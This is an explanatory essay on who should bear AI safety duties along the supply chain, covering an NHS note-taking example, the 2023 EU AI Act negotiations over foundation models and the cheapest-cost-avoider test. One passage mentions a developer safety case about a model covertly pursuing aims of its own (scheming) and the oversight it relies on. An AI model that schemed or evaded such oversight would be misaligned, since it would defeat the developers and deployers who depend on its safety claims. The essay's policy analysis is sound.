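# Who should bear AI safety duties: upstream developers or downstream deployers

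## The AI supply chain and the duties in dispute

Most AI products pass through several organisations before anyone uses them. The chain starts with a foundation model, which a company trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. European Union law calls it a general-purpose AI model. Few companies can afford to make one. In *Global AI Governance* (2024), Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer put the cost of developing a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 at around one hundred million dollars, and called that estimate conservative. Most firms that sell AI products therefore rent or download a model that someone else trained.

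When such a product harms people, or looks likely to, lawmakers have to decide which of these organisations was responsible for keeping it safe. Some would place the main duties on the few companies that train foundation models. Others would place them on the organisations that deploy the products or on whoever makes money from the products, or would divide the duties according to the hazard. The European Union adopted one answer in its AI Act of 2024. The think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE, 2025) describes the Act as distributing duties that apply before any harm occurs along a chain of three layers (model providers, system providers and deployers).

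### Four roles in one product

Suppose a hospital in England buys a note-taking assistant. A microphone in the consulting room picks up the conversation between doctor and patient, software turns the speech into text, and a language model condenses the text into a clinical note or a referral letter. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and files it in the patient's record. Such products, called ambient scribes, are already in use. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for health managers considering them, lists ways they can go wrong. They can make mistakes with clinical terms, abbreviations, fast speech and some accents, leave things out, or turn a patient's hypothetical remark into a confirmed diagnosis.

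The upstream developer is the company that trained the foundation model. It chose the training data and method, and built in any safeguards the model has. It can test the model for general faults, such as inventing facts or repeating personal data from its training set, but it cannot know at that stage that the model will later be used to write up consultations in a kidney clinic.

A second company may then train the model further on, say, thousands of medical letters, a process known as fine-tuning. That company is a downstream modifier. It knows what it added, but it may not know enough about the underlying model to tell what else the change has done. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, describe this as a problem that runs both ways, since the upstream developer is equally unlikely to predict every modification that others will make. (They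 call these parties "downstream developers" and include among them firms that extend a model with surrounding software, without retraining it.)

The integrator is the software firm that turns the model into a product with a stated purpose. It picks the model, writes the standing instructions that accompany every transcript, designs the screen where the doctor sees the draft, and connects the product to the hospital's record system. The stated purpose matters legally because, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, a product whose maker intends it to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions counts as a medical device and must meet the rules for one. But the integrator cannot fully control what the product is used for. Because a language model accepts free text, a doctor can type an instruction that draws a suggested diagnosis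 from a product meant only to take notes, perhaps without intending to. NHS England expects suppliers to build in safeguards against this.

The hospital is the deployer. It decides which clinics get the assistant, trains the staff, and requires a doctor to approve each note. It can check the notes against what later happened to the patients, and it can switch the assistant off. It usually can't change the model itself.

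One organisation can fill several of these roles, as a large technology company does when it sells a scribe that runs on its own model. An organisation can also move from one role to another. Under the AI Act, as Hacker and colleagues explain, a deployer takes on the duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, significantly modifies one, or adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use such as recruitment or medical diagnosis. Fine-tuning is hard to classify because a light adjustment may leave the risks unchanged or remove the safeguards. The law firm CMS reports in *General-purpose AI models* that the European Commission issued guidance in July 2025 limiting when a downstream modifier becomes the provider of a new model.

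### Hosted access and open weights

How much each party can see and change depends heavily on how the upstream developer supplies the model. Under hosted access, the model stays on computers that the developer controls. The software firm sends each transcript over the internet and gets a draft note back. The developer can filter requests, watch for misuse, repair a fault for all its customers at once, and cut a customer off. But contracts and privacy law limit what it may keep or read when the text concerns patients. The software firm and the hospital see the model's inputs and outputs. Teichmann (2026) observes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that only the provider, not a deployer in this position, can realistically explain how the model works inside.

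Hosting also has drawbacks for the hospital. NHS England considers the lack of control over an external model's processing and data handling a risk in itself. The developer may also replace the model with a newer version, which may change the assistant's notes even though neither the software firm nor the hospital has changed anything.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The software firm can run its copy on its own machines, or on the hospital's so that no recording leaves the building. It can also inspect the model, fine-tune it and keep the same version for years. The upstream developer cannot see what the firm does with its copy, and cannot correct or recall it. If the firm's fine-tuning weakens a safeguard, the developer will probably never find out. Williams and colleagues therefore expect modification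 to carry greater risks when a developer has released the weights.

Some arrangements fall in between. A developer may sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, keeping the weights while the customer supplies the training examples. The customer then shapes the model, but the developer can at least inspect the examples.

### Preventive duties and liability

Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the draft note omits it, and another doctor relies on the note and prescribes penicillin. The law can apply at two points in this sequence.

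A preventive duty applies before anyone comes to harm. It may oblige a company to test the assistant, document its limits or monitor its performance, and a regulator can enforce it even if no patient is ever injured. Liability arises after an injury, when the patient claims compensation and a court decides who owes it. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that liability also helps prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. Fines belong with the preventive duties because they punish a breach. Under the AI Act, as Teichmann notes, they do not directly compensate the person whom the breach injured.

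Preventive rules have the advantage over liability where harm is quick or irreversible, as with many medical errors. But lawmakers have to guess in advance what will go wrong, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that with a technology of so many uses, the rules may restrict harmless activity too. Liability lets courts develop the law from real cases, but only after people have been hurt. Under preventive rules, companies pay for compliance first and usually pass the cost on to customers, whereas under liability an injured person bears the loss first and must sue to recover it. Patients whose records pick up small errors, none of them worth a lawyer's fee, may never recover anything.

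A law that assigns the testing of AI products does not settle who pays when a tested product fails, because the two kinds of obligation can fall on different parties. In England, the supplier of a note-taking assistant has to show that its product is safe. But according to NHS England, a patient's claim may default to the NHS trust, the public body that runs the hospital, if nobody can establish which party is liable or if the supplier doesn't have enough insurance, because a trust owes its patients a duty of care that it cannot hand to anyone else. The trust may then pursue the supplier, and a well-drafted contract will specify in advance who reimburses whom.

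### Who writes the safety case

The preventive duty to make a safety case shows particularly well why the roles matter. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) take the idea from aerospace, healthcare and other safety-critical industries, and stress the importance of the application and environment. The same humanoid robot needs different precautions in a care home, where it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, than in a factory, where the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff and the main precaution may be a reliable way to disable the robot before they start work.

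A safety case for the hospital's assistant would have to support at least three claims: that the model seldom invents or drops clinical facts, that the product shows every draft to a doctor before it enters the record, and that the hospital's doctors do read the drafts, even at the end of a long clinic. The upstream developer and any downstream modifier hold most of the evidence for the first claim, the software firm for the second, and the hospital for the third. No party can therefore write the whole safety case alone, and if the law does not say who writes which part, each can assume that another has done it.

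The National Health Service in England divides safety duties for health IT systems between manufacturers and hospitals. Under a standard called DCB0129, the manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer and keeps safety documentation from design through to delivery. Under a companion standard, DCB0160, the hospital assesses the risks of using the system in its own setting. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, the manufacturer must give the hospital its safety case report, including any "transferred" controls, which are precautions left for the hospital to carry out. This division could still change, since NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* opened both standards to consultation. The standards have no separate role for a company that trained a general model but doesn't make health software or treat patients.

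In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested whether a deployer could build its safety case on the developer's. They played the staff of a fictional robotics company that wanted to write product code with an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims of its own. The robotics company could make little use of it. The argument covered deployment inside Google, where the developer could rely on its own oversight, which a customer does not acquire with the model. "Severe harm" appeared to mean losses above $1 billion, while the fictional company's limit was $10 million. Several objections to the argument also remained unanswered.

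The exercise used an invented customer and one published safety case, so it cannot show how often real integrators face the same problem. But the mismatch between a developer's assumptions and a customer's circumstances is not specific to robots. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply a safety case for the model as a component, as makers of car and railway parts do. It would state the conditions under which its claims hold, what the integrator must do, the model's known failure modes, and test results for an identified version. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed only that developers consider sharing their safety cases, redacted if necessary, with the firms that build on their models.

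Such a component case is hard to write. McDermid and colleagues recall advising on an electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or motors only at the rear. Covering every possible arrangement proved more complicated than analysing one actual car. A foundation model has far more possible uses than a motor.

### Principles for assigning a duty

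Safety duties can be assigned on several competing principles. One is *control*, which places a duty on the party that can change whatever causes the harm. Product safety law applies this principle by placing the primary duties on manufacturers, who control the design.

Under *knowledge of use*, the duty falls on the party that can foresee the harm. This matters most for context-dependent hazards, which a party can recognise only if it knows who uses the system, where and how. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of an AI-generated article, which may be satire or disinformation depending on how people distribute and receive it. Child sexual abuse material, by contrast, is harmful in any setting.

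The *number of parties* matters for enforcement. A regulator can watch a handful of large companies more closely than thousands of small ones, and large companies tend to have the staff to comply and a reputation to lose. Downstream modifiers, by contrast, range from individuals to large corporations, and Williams and colleagues expect their number to grow.

According to the principle of *benefit*, those who gain from an activity should bear the cost of making it safe, much as environmental law makes polluters pay. Almost everyone in an AI supply chain gains something, so applying the principle requires a way to compare their gains.

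Teichmann uses all of these principles except the number of parties to map duties onto roles, and separately lists *capability*, meaning the expertise, computing power and money that a duty requires. The party with control often has capability too, but a small firm that has downloaded an open-weight model is free to retrain it and may lack the means to do so. Economists of accident law add a test that applies across all of these. They look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can reduce the combined cost of accidents and precautions at the least expense.

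The principles can point to different parties for a single fault in the hospital's assistant. A patient tells her doctor that she would have to stop driving if she turned out to have epilepsy. The draft note lists epilepsy as a diagnosis, and the doctor, running late, signs it. To make this error less likely, the upstream developer could have trained the model to distinguish suppositions from facts, the software firm could have displayed the patient's own words beside each diagnosis, and the hospital could have given its doctors more time to check. Knowledge of use points to the hospital, because it knows how its clinics run and how rushed its doctors are. The number of parties points to the upstream developer, since one improvement to the model may reach every product that relies on it. Benefit gives no quick answer, because the developer earns a fee on each note, the software firm sells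 the subscription, and the hospital saves its doctors' time. Capability points to different parties for different tasks, since the developer can retrain the model but only the hospital can readily check the notes against its patients.

These answers can change depending on how the developer supplied the model. If the software firm downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them, that firm, which may have a dozen employees, now controls the model in the hospital. A rule that places duties on whoever controls the model would then bind the firm, but a rule designed to bind as few parties as possible would still bind the upstream developer, which can no longer alter the copy that is writing the notes.

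## The 2023 fight in the European Union over foundation-model duties

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed an AI Act that based duties on an AI system's purpose. The draft would have banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as recruitment and policing, and left most other AI alone. A software firm that used a rented foundation model to build a tool for ranking job applicants would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, because it chose the tool's purpose. The company that trained the model would have had no duties, since it chose no particular purpose.

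The draft could become law only if both the Council, which represents national governments, and the elected European Parliament agreed to it. By the summer of 2023, both wanted to extend the duties upstream. That November, the French, German and Italian governments tried to keep foundation models out of the binding rules, and for about a month it was uncertain whether the Act would pass.

### From the use to the model

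At first the governments kept to the Commission's approach. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) describes how Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, added an article confirming that general-purpose AI stayed outside the Act unless someone sold or used it for a regulated purpose. But in May 2022 France, then holding the presidency, proposed separate obligations for "general purpose AI systems" (Council of the EU, 2022), meaning systems that perform widely applicable functions, such as translation or speech recognition, and could go into many other products. The definition included open-source systems.

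The governments agreed on their common position in December 2022, under the Czech presidency. The Council of the EU announced in a press release that some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk products, but that secondary legislation would later determine how. The supplier of the system underneath the recruitment tool would therefore have acquired duties of its own, though it could not yet know what they were. The employers' federation BusinessEurope complained that broad rules on general-purpose AI contradicted the logic of a law based on the risk of each use, and the German digital association Bitkom (2022) objected to leaving such a central question to the EU's administration.

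OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying as high-risk any system that could write complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative member, replied that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes what happened next. Parliament dropped the blanket classification and in June adopted a new Article 28b, which would require providers of foundation models to account to the authorities for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Providers of models that generated content would also have to ensure that people knew a machine had produced it, and publish a summary of the copyrighted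 material used in training. Researchers at Stanford University compared existing models with these requirements and found that most developers fell short, often by disclosing little about copyrighted data or energy use.

Article 28b applied regardless of how anyone later used the model. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from the Spanish presidency to the member states' ambassadors, contrasts the Council's approach with Parliament's. The governments wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk ones, so the duties still depended on possible use. Parliament wanted duties to apply before anyone built the model into a product. The presidency thought that both had the same concerns and that it could merge the two texts.

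### The Spanish presidency's two tiers

Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text of an EU law in closed meetings called trilogues. Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, negotiated for the member governments. In October it suggested sorting foundation models into tiers, and after the trilogue of 24 October a deal looked close. Parliament's negotiators were willing to drop uniform duties for all foundation models.

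Spain set out the obligations in a draft of 5 November, which Kohn and van Neerven summarise. Every provider of a foundation model would have to document the model's capabilities and limits and show that it had complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to enter them in a public EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, negotiators in October had described this upper tier as models whose capabilities "may not yet be fully understood", and had considered regular vetting by outside experts and a compulsory strategy for reducing risks.

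The draft also covered general-purpose systems. A provider that licensed one to a company for a high-risk use would have had to state the likely high-risk uses and give the company the information it needed to comply. The maker of the recruitment tool would still have had to meet the high-risk requirements, but with the provider's help.

Two days later, Spain proposed that only the Commission should investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models. Under this proposal, the Commission could have required a provider to give it access to the model, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

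The negotiators had not agreed which models belonged in the upper tier. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the Act itself. Mangin's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reports that Spain had also proposed abolishing the exemptions for open-source models. That would have affected the French start-up Mistral, whose first model was open-weight.

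### The breakdown and the three-country paper

On Friday 10 November Parliament's team walked out of a technical meeting. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported the following Monday that Spain no longer had a clear negotiating mandate, because several large member states had asked it to withdraw the tiered approach. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) dates the walk-out to 9 November and places it in the Council's telecommunications working party, but that is a committee of the member states, so the firm may have confused two meetings held on consecutive days. The professional association IAPP (2023) and the law firm DLA Piper, in *EU AI Act update* (2023), both give 10 November. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss who took part, also implied that date when he told the IAPP the next week that he would have put the Act's chances at 10 percent at most "last Friday as we in Parliament left the room".

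On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a short informal paper explaining their position, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the Act regulates the application of AI "and not the technology as such", because the inherent risks lie in the application. They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, which can be put directly to a specific use. They opposed what they called untested norms for the foundation models underlying these systems, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

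The only mandatory part was a model card, which each developer would have to publish to describe how its model works, its capabilities and its limits. The card might include the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report developers that broke the code. No penalties would apply at first. If developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches of the transparency requirements during an observation period, the EU could create sanctions after an impact assessment.

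The three governments were returning to the principle behind the 2021 draft, that duties should follow knowledge of use. This principle has considerable merit because the same model can rank job applicants or suggest recipes, and only the first use can cost someone a job. But even when harm occurs in use, whoever controls the use may not be able to prevent it. The governments seem to have accepted this in part, because they also wanted the codes to secure foundation models "against abuse" and expected developers to report red-teaming. Neither makes much sense unless developers can reduce some hazards in the model itself.

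Their opposition to tiers is harder to explain, and they gave no reason for it. The heaviest duties would have fallen mainly on American companies, as Kohn and van Neerven point out, so a tiered law might have helped European competitors. Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha feared that regulation would slow them down just as they were catching up. Critics of the tiers also called them a "regulation within regulation" that departed from the Act's focus on uses. A company that hopes to build one of the most powerful models may also expect the upper tier to apply to it one day.

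In *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), Euractiv reported on the three countries' paper and quoted an official in Parliament as saying, "This is a declaration of war." To pass the Act, the Council needed the support of governments representing 65 percent of the EU's population. The three countries represented nearly half of it and needed only one more government to block the Act. On 21 November, Table.Media saw no prospect of a qualified majority for statutory rules on foundation models.

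The Commission had meanwhile offered a compromise that kept the tiers but softened the duties. Developers would publish model cards, models posing a systemic risk would face extra monitoring, and codes of practice would fill in the details. Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept a code if it came with binding duties, particularly on testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. Spain told them on 27 November that it did not intend to go beyond codes, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

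### The open letters and the Stanford proposal

In late November the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed two open letters in favour of binding rules, one to the German government and one to policymakers generally. Another signatory, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, reprinted long passages from both in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*.

The signatories told the German government that only the provider of a foundation model knows its training data, the design of its guardrails and its likely vulnerabilities. They wrote that severe risks "won't be mitigated at all" if providers do not deal with them. They rejected self-regulation because a single unsafe model could endanger the public even if nearly every company obeyed a code.

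In the general letter, the signatories called a foundation model a potential "single point of failure for thousands of downstream applications". They argued that a company that adapts a model usually cannot fix flaws in the model itself, so responsibility should lie with those who can. By their count, upstream rules would bind fewer than 20 companies worldwide. Without such rules, they warned, European firms that deployed the models would become "liability magnets".

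The passages that Marcus reprinted contain arguments but no test results or cost figures. The general claim that nobody downstream can mitigate these risks is too strong. For example, the software firm behind a hospital's note-taking assistant can show every draft to a doctor, who can catch some of the model's errors. The claim is more plausible for deliberate misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, because the deployer may be the one misusing the model. The signatories and the three governments were largely concerned with different hazards, and neither side said much about the other's.

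Jascha Bareis also argued in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) that the three-country plan would shift all compliance and liability costs from the largest AI companies to thousands of public agencies and smaller firms. That is a serious objection to leaving developers with almost no duties. But Bareis overstated the case by describing the plan as lofty principles with no external check, since it included compulsory model cards, a body that could inspect them and possible later sanctions. The dispute was also over preventive duties, and lighter ones for developers would not by themselves have moved all the liability to deployers.

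On 1 December, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published a detailed proposal that it hoped all the negotiators could accept. The center considered it "myopic" to place every burden on downstream firms, because developers play an outsized part in the supply chain and often have the bargaining power to shape its contracts. For example, a hospital supplier that cannot negotiate better terms may have to accept the model with whatever information the developer provides.

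The centre proposed two tiers of duties. All commercial providers, and any others with ample resources, would have to register their models and publish a report covering data sources, computing power, energy, capabilities, risks, test results and permitted uses. Providers of high-impact models would also have to red-team them, give approved outside auditors access, report harmful incidents, secure the models' parameters and build in safeguards against illegal content.

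Because European developers complained of the expense, the researchers roughly estimated the cost of each disclosure. They expected most to cost very little, since a company already knows its model's size or its terms of service. Describing and summarising the training data would cost more, as would explaining how the developer had dealt with each risk. These estimates were informal and left out the cost of legal staff, and the researchers could not confidently estimate costs for the upper tier. They asked the objectors to say which items were too expensive.

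They also wanted to assign models to the upper tier based on their demonstrated effect on society, measured for instance by the number of paying customers or of high-risk products built on the model. A small model used in thousands of recruitment tools could then qualify, while a huge model with few users might not.

### Who lobbied for what

Since before ChatGPT's release, large American developers had argued that the law should regulate uses of AI. Microsoft asked in March 2023 for rules that targeted risky applications and not the underlying technology, according to Commission minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory. OpenAI had taken the same position in 2022. By the autumn, however, the companies wanted different things. Microsoft, which had also asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts, wrote to member states on 13 October that the Act should cover only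 the most capable foundation models. A few days later, Google called on negotiators to reject the upper tier, comparing it to regulating the details of a car's production instead of crash-testing the car. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

Mistral campaigned against the proposed duties as too heavy for a new company. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, helped launch an open letter from 150 European companies warning of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks". He also wrote that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reported that in Germany, Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers called for regulating the applications of AI models rather than the models themselves.

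Stanford CRFM recorded a split between two industry groups. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, wanted requirements on foundation models. DigitalEurope, whose members include foundation-model developers, opposed a two-tier regime. The difference makes sense, because a small firm that builds on another company's model benefits when the developer has to document it.

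The companies had access to officials, though the number of meetings doesn't show whether they changed anyone's mind. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, up to the autumn. Of these, 84 were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. It later put the industry share for 2023 at 78 percent, down from about 86 percent in the first count. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November.

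Some evidence suggests that France changed its position. The government proposed duties on general-purpose systems in 2022, but a year and a half later it led the opposition to duties on foundation models. Cédric O had called for more regulation while in office. He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the record of a parliamentary hearing, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). The founder of another start-up, Dust, wrote after a dinner with President Macron that he had seen the state make an announcement based on something he had said the week before. Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a sign of influence on the AI Act, but the quoted remark does not mention the Act. The reversal was also incomplete, since France still accepted rules for general-purpose systems in November 2023.

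Aleph Alpha's demand closely resembles the position Germany took, but the German economy ministry (BMWK) had its own reasons to favour local developers before the autumn campaign. In an April briefing, *KI-Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), officials warned that Germany was becoming dependent on American models and that its companies might end up as mere users of products whose makers set the rules. They noted that 73 percent of large AI models since 2017 had come from the United States. The briefing named Aleph Alpha among Germany's relatively successful developers, but it recommended investment and did not ask for an exemption from the AI Act. It also drew on a study by an AI industry association, so industry was already helping to shape the ministry's thinking.

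No published document shows a minister adopting a position because a company asked for it. The argument that risk lies in applications was also too common to trace to one lobbyist, since the Commission's first draft relied on it. The most likely explanation is that Mistral and Aleph Alpha pointed governments that already wanted a domestic AI industry to a specific provision to oppose.

The suspicion that Mistral acted as a front for Microsoft has less support. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied, and Green members of Parliament later asked the Commission to examine the suspicion. The overlap raises a fair question about disclosure. But Microsoft had told governments in October that it would accept rules for the most capable models, while the three governments that supported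 Mistral's position rejected a separate tier for those models.

### The December deal

Spain sent the ambassadors a new text on 28 November, and negotiators had a further version, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), by the final trilogue on 6 December. The two texts differed on several points, but both used training computation, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), as a sign of a model's power.

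| | Text of 28 November | Text of 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Computation that places a model in the upper tier | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Threshold based on reach | 10,000 business users in the EU | None in the classification article |
| Standardised evaluation of the model | All providers | Upper tier only |
| Adversarial testing | Not listed | Upper tier |
| Reporting of energy use | Left as a question for governments | Upper tier |
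| Open-source models | Exemption left as a question for governments | Exempt from most duties unless in the upper tier |

Lowering the computing threshold tenfold brought more models into the upper tier, where they faced stricter testing. Providers of other models no longer had to run standardised evaluations. Removing the threshold for business users also moved the text away from Stanford's idea of judging a model by its effect on society.

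The negotiators agreed provisional terms on foundation models during a 22-hour session that ended on the morning of 7 December. Police use of AI took longer to settle, and they concluded the whole Act after about 36 hours of talks. The terms on foundation models stayed close to the 6 December text.

Parliament, like the signatories of the open letters, had argued for duties on developers because they control the model and know about it. It won legal duties that apply before anyone chooses a use for the model, including a public summary of the training content, required even for open-source models, but it gave up much of Article 28b. For models below the threshold, most of the remaining duties concerned transparency, and Corporate Europe Observatory most regretted the loss of checks on fundamental rights. The 6 December text also did not require outside audits, although Spain had considered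 requiring them in October. This suited Microsoft, but the record does not show whether the company's request was the reason.

The three governments had based their argument on knowledge of how models are used, and they got much of what they wanted for models below the threshold. The required documentation resembled their model cards, and developers could rely on codes of practice to show compliance. But the governments failed to prevent binding duties or a second tier. An upper-tier developer that did not join the code would have to satisfy the Commission another way. At a Science Media Center (2023) briefing on 7 December, one expert concluded from the emerging terms that the three countries' opposition to binding rules had not prevailed. He welcomed this because a company can leave a voluntary code, as Twitter had done under Elon Musk.

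Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, nevertheless called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, credited late improvements to the text. They had some reason to be content, because in March 2024, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only model in the world above the threshold.

Spain kept its two tiers, which were based on capability and on how few companies could train the largest models. None of the main proposals allocated duties by who profited. Small firms did gain practical help from model developers. The maker of the recruitment tool still had to meet the high-risk requirements, but the developer of a proprietary model now had to give that maker enough information to understand the model's limits and meet its own obligations.

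## The cheapest cost avoider test

Both sides in the 2023 dispute argued about who could prevent harm. Apart from Stanford's rough figures for disclosure, hardly anyone said what a precaution would cost or how much harm it would prevent. Economists of accident law treat these as the main questions, and many conclude that the law should place the cost of accidents on the cheapest cost avoider. Their reasoning starts from a case in which safety is the same whoever the law holds liable.

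### Coase's bargain and the people outside it

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase imagined a farmer and a cattle-raiser on neighbouring land. One straying steer destroys a ton of crops a year, two destroy three tons, three destroy six and four destroy ten. A ton sells for $1, and a fence would cost $9 a year.

If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, a third steer costs him $3 a year in compensation, so he keeps it only if the extra meat is worth more than that plus his other costs. With four steers he would owe $10, so he pays for the fence instead. If the law leaves the loss with the farmer, the farmer would pay up to $3 a year to have the herd cut from three steers to two. The cattle-raiser gives up that $3 if he keeps the third steer, so it costs him the same as before. He ends up with the same herd under either rule, and the law affects only which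 man is richer.

The same thing can happen between two companies. Suppose a bank loses $100,000 a year through errors by an AI assistant that processes payments, and the model's developer could prevent them for $30,000. If the developer has to pay for the errors, it will fix the model. If the bank has to pay, it will offer the developer between $30,000 and $100,000 to fix it.

But suppose the errors delay payments to 10,000 people who have no account at the bank, costing each of them $10. The total harm is still $100,000 and the fix still costs $30,000. None of these people has a contract with either company, and most don't know that a model caused the delay. To pay for the fix, at least 3,000 of them would have to find one another, agree on their shares and negotiate with the developer, to save $10 each. If the law leaves the loss with them, the bank and the developer can both ignore it.

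Coase recognized that bargaining has transaction costs, including the work of finding the other party, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that people keep to it. He thought government regulation was most likely to help where harm reaches many people, as factory smoke does, though he warned that general rules would be enforced in some cases where they plainly didn't fit. Economists later named his bargaining result the Coase theorem, but according to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020), he did not intend to offer a theorem, and bargaining without transaction costs was little more than a convenient fiction for exposing errors in the economics of his day. Citing Coase to show that liability for AI makes no difference therefore reverses his argument.

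His reasoning does help to separate the decision to make someone in the supply chain bear the cost from the choice of which company should. If the law makes the bank liable to the 10,000 strangers, the bank has the same reason to pay for the fix as when the losses were its own. Making the developer liable would also produce the fix. The first decision therefore matters a great deal, and the choice of company matters less, provided the companies can bargain cheaply. Often they can't, because a developer with thousands of customers sells on standard terms, and a firm that downloads an open-weight model may never speak to the developer.

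### Calabresi's test

Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, proposed a way to choose who should be responsible when bargaining fails. As the judge Richard Posner recounts in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005), Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) treats as an axiom that accident law exists mainly to reduce the sum of accident costs and avoidance costs. On this view, some accidents are not worth preventing. A hospital that employed three doctors to check every AI-drafted letter would make fewer errors, but its patients would be better off if two of those doctors treated people instead.

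Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* sets out the three kinds of cost that Calabresi wanted to minimise. Primary costs are the injuries and the precautions against them. Secondary costs depend on how widely the loss is spread, since a manufacturer can recover it through slightly higher prices while a single victim may be ruined. Tertiary costs are those of running the courts and other institutions. The search for the cheapest cost avoider deals mainly with primary costs, and whether that party can afford to pay is a separate matter.

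Calabresi borrows from Coase to define the cheapest cost avoider. If an arbitrarily chosen person had to bear the cost of the accidents, the cheapest cost avoider is whoever that person would find it most worthwhile to "bribe" to behave differently. For example, a patient who had to pay for every error in a hospital's AI-drafted notes might pay the developer, the software firm or the hospital to take more care, and the cheapest cost avoider is whichever of them would be the best use of her money.

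Calabresi and a colleague, Jon Hirschoff, restated the test for courts in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), translated into Spanish as *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*. They compared it with the usual test for negligence, which Judge Learned Hand put as a formula in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. A judge or jury has to estimate all three. Calabresi and Hirschoff would have the court decide only which party is best placed to compare the costs and act on the comparison. That party then pays for the accidents whether or not it was careless, so it can skip a precaution it judges too expensive and pay the damages.

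Their examples depend on what each party knows and can change. Suppose a product causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A warning does little to help a user who can't tell whether he is the one, whereas the manufacturer can look for a safer formula or a test that identifies the people at risk. Once such a test exists, the user can best decide whether to take the risk if the product is a cosmetic with many substitutes. But if it is the only drug that will save his life, he has no real choice, and the manufacturer remains the better party to bear the cost.

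Warnings do not settle who should be liable either. A lawnmower's maker may tell customers to avoid stony ground, but people will mow there anyway, and Calabresi and Hirschoff would not let the warning excuse the maker when a stone hits a passer-by. However, someone who drives the mower along a pavement knows more about that risk than the maker does. By the same reasoning, a supplier of note-taking software could not escape liability just by telling doctors to check every draft, because some tired doctors will predictably sign without reading. But if a hospital used the software to sort emergency calls, it could judge the danger better than the supplier.

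The party that can best judge a risk may not be the one that can best reduce it. Calabresi and Hirschoff acknowledged this in a footnote and said that a court would then have to weigh the parties' comparative advantages. The problem deserves more attention in AI supply chains, where it is common. For example, a hospital may see which of a model's drafting errors hurt its patients, but it usually can't change the model.

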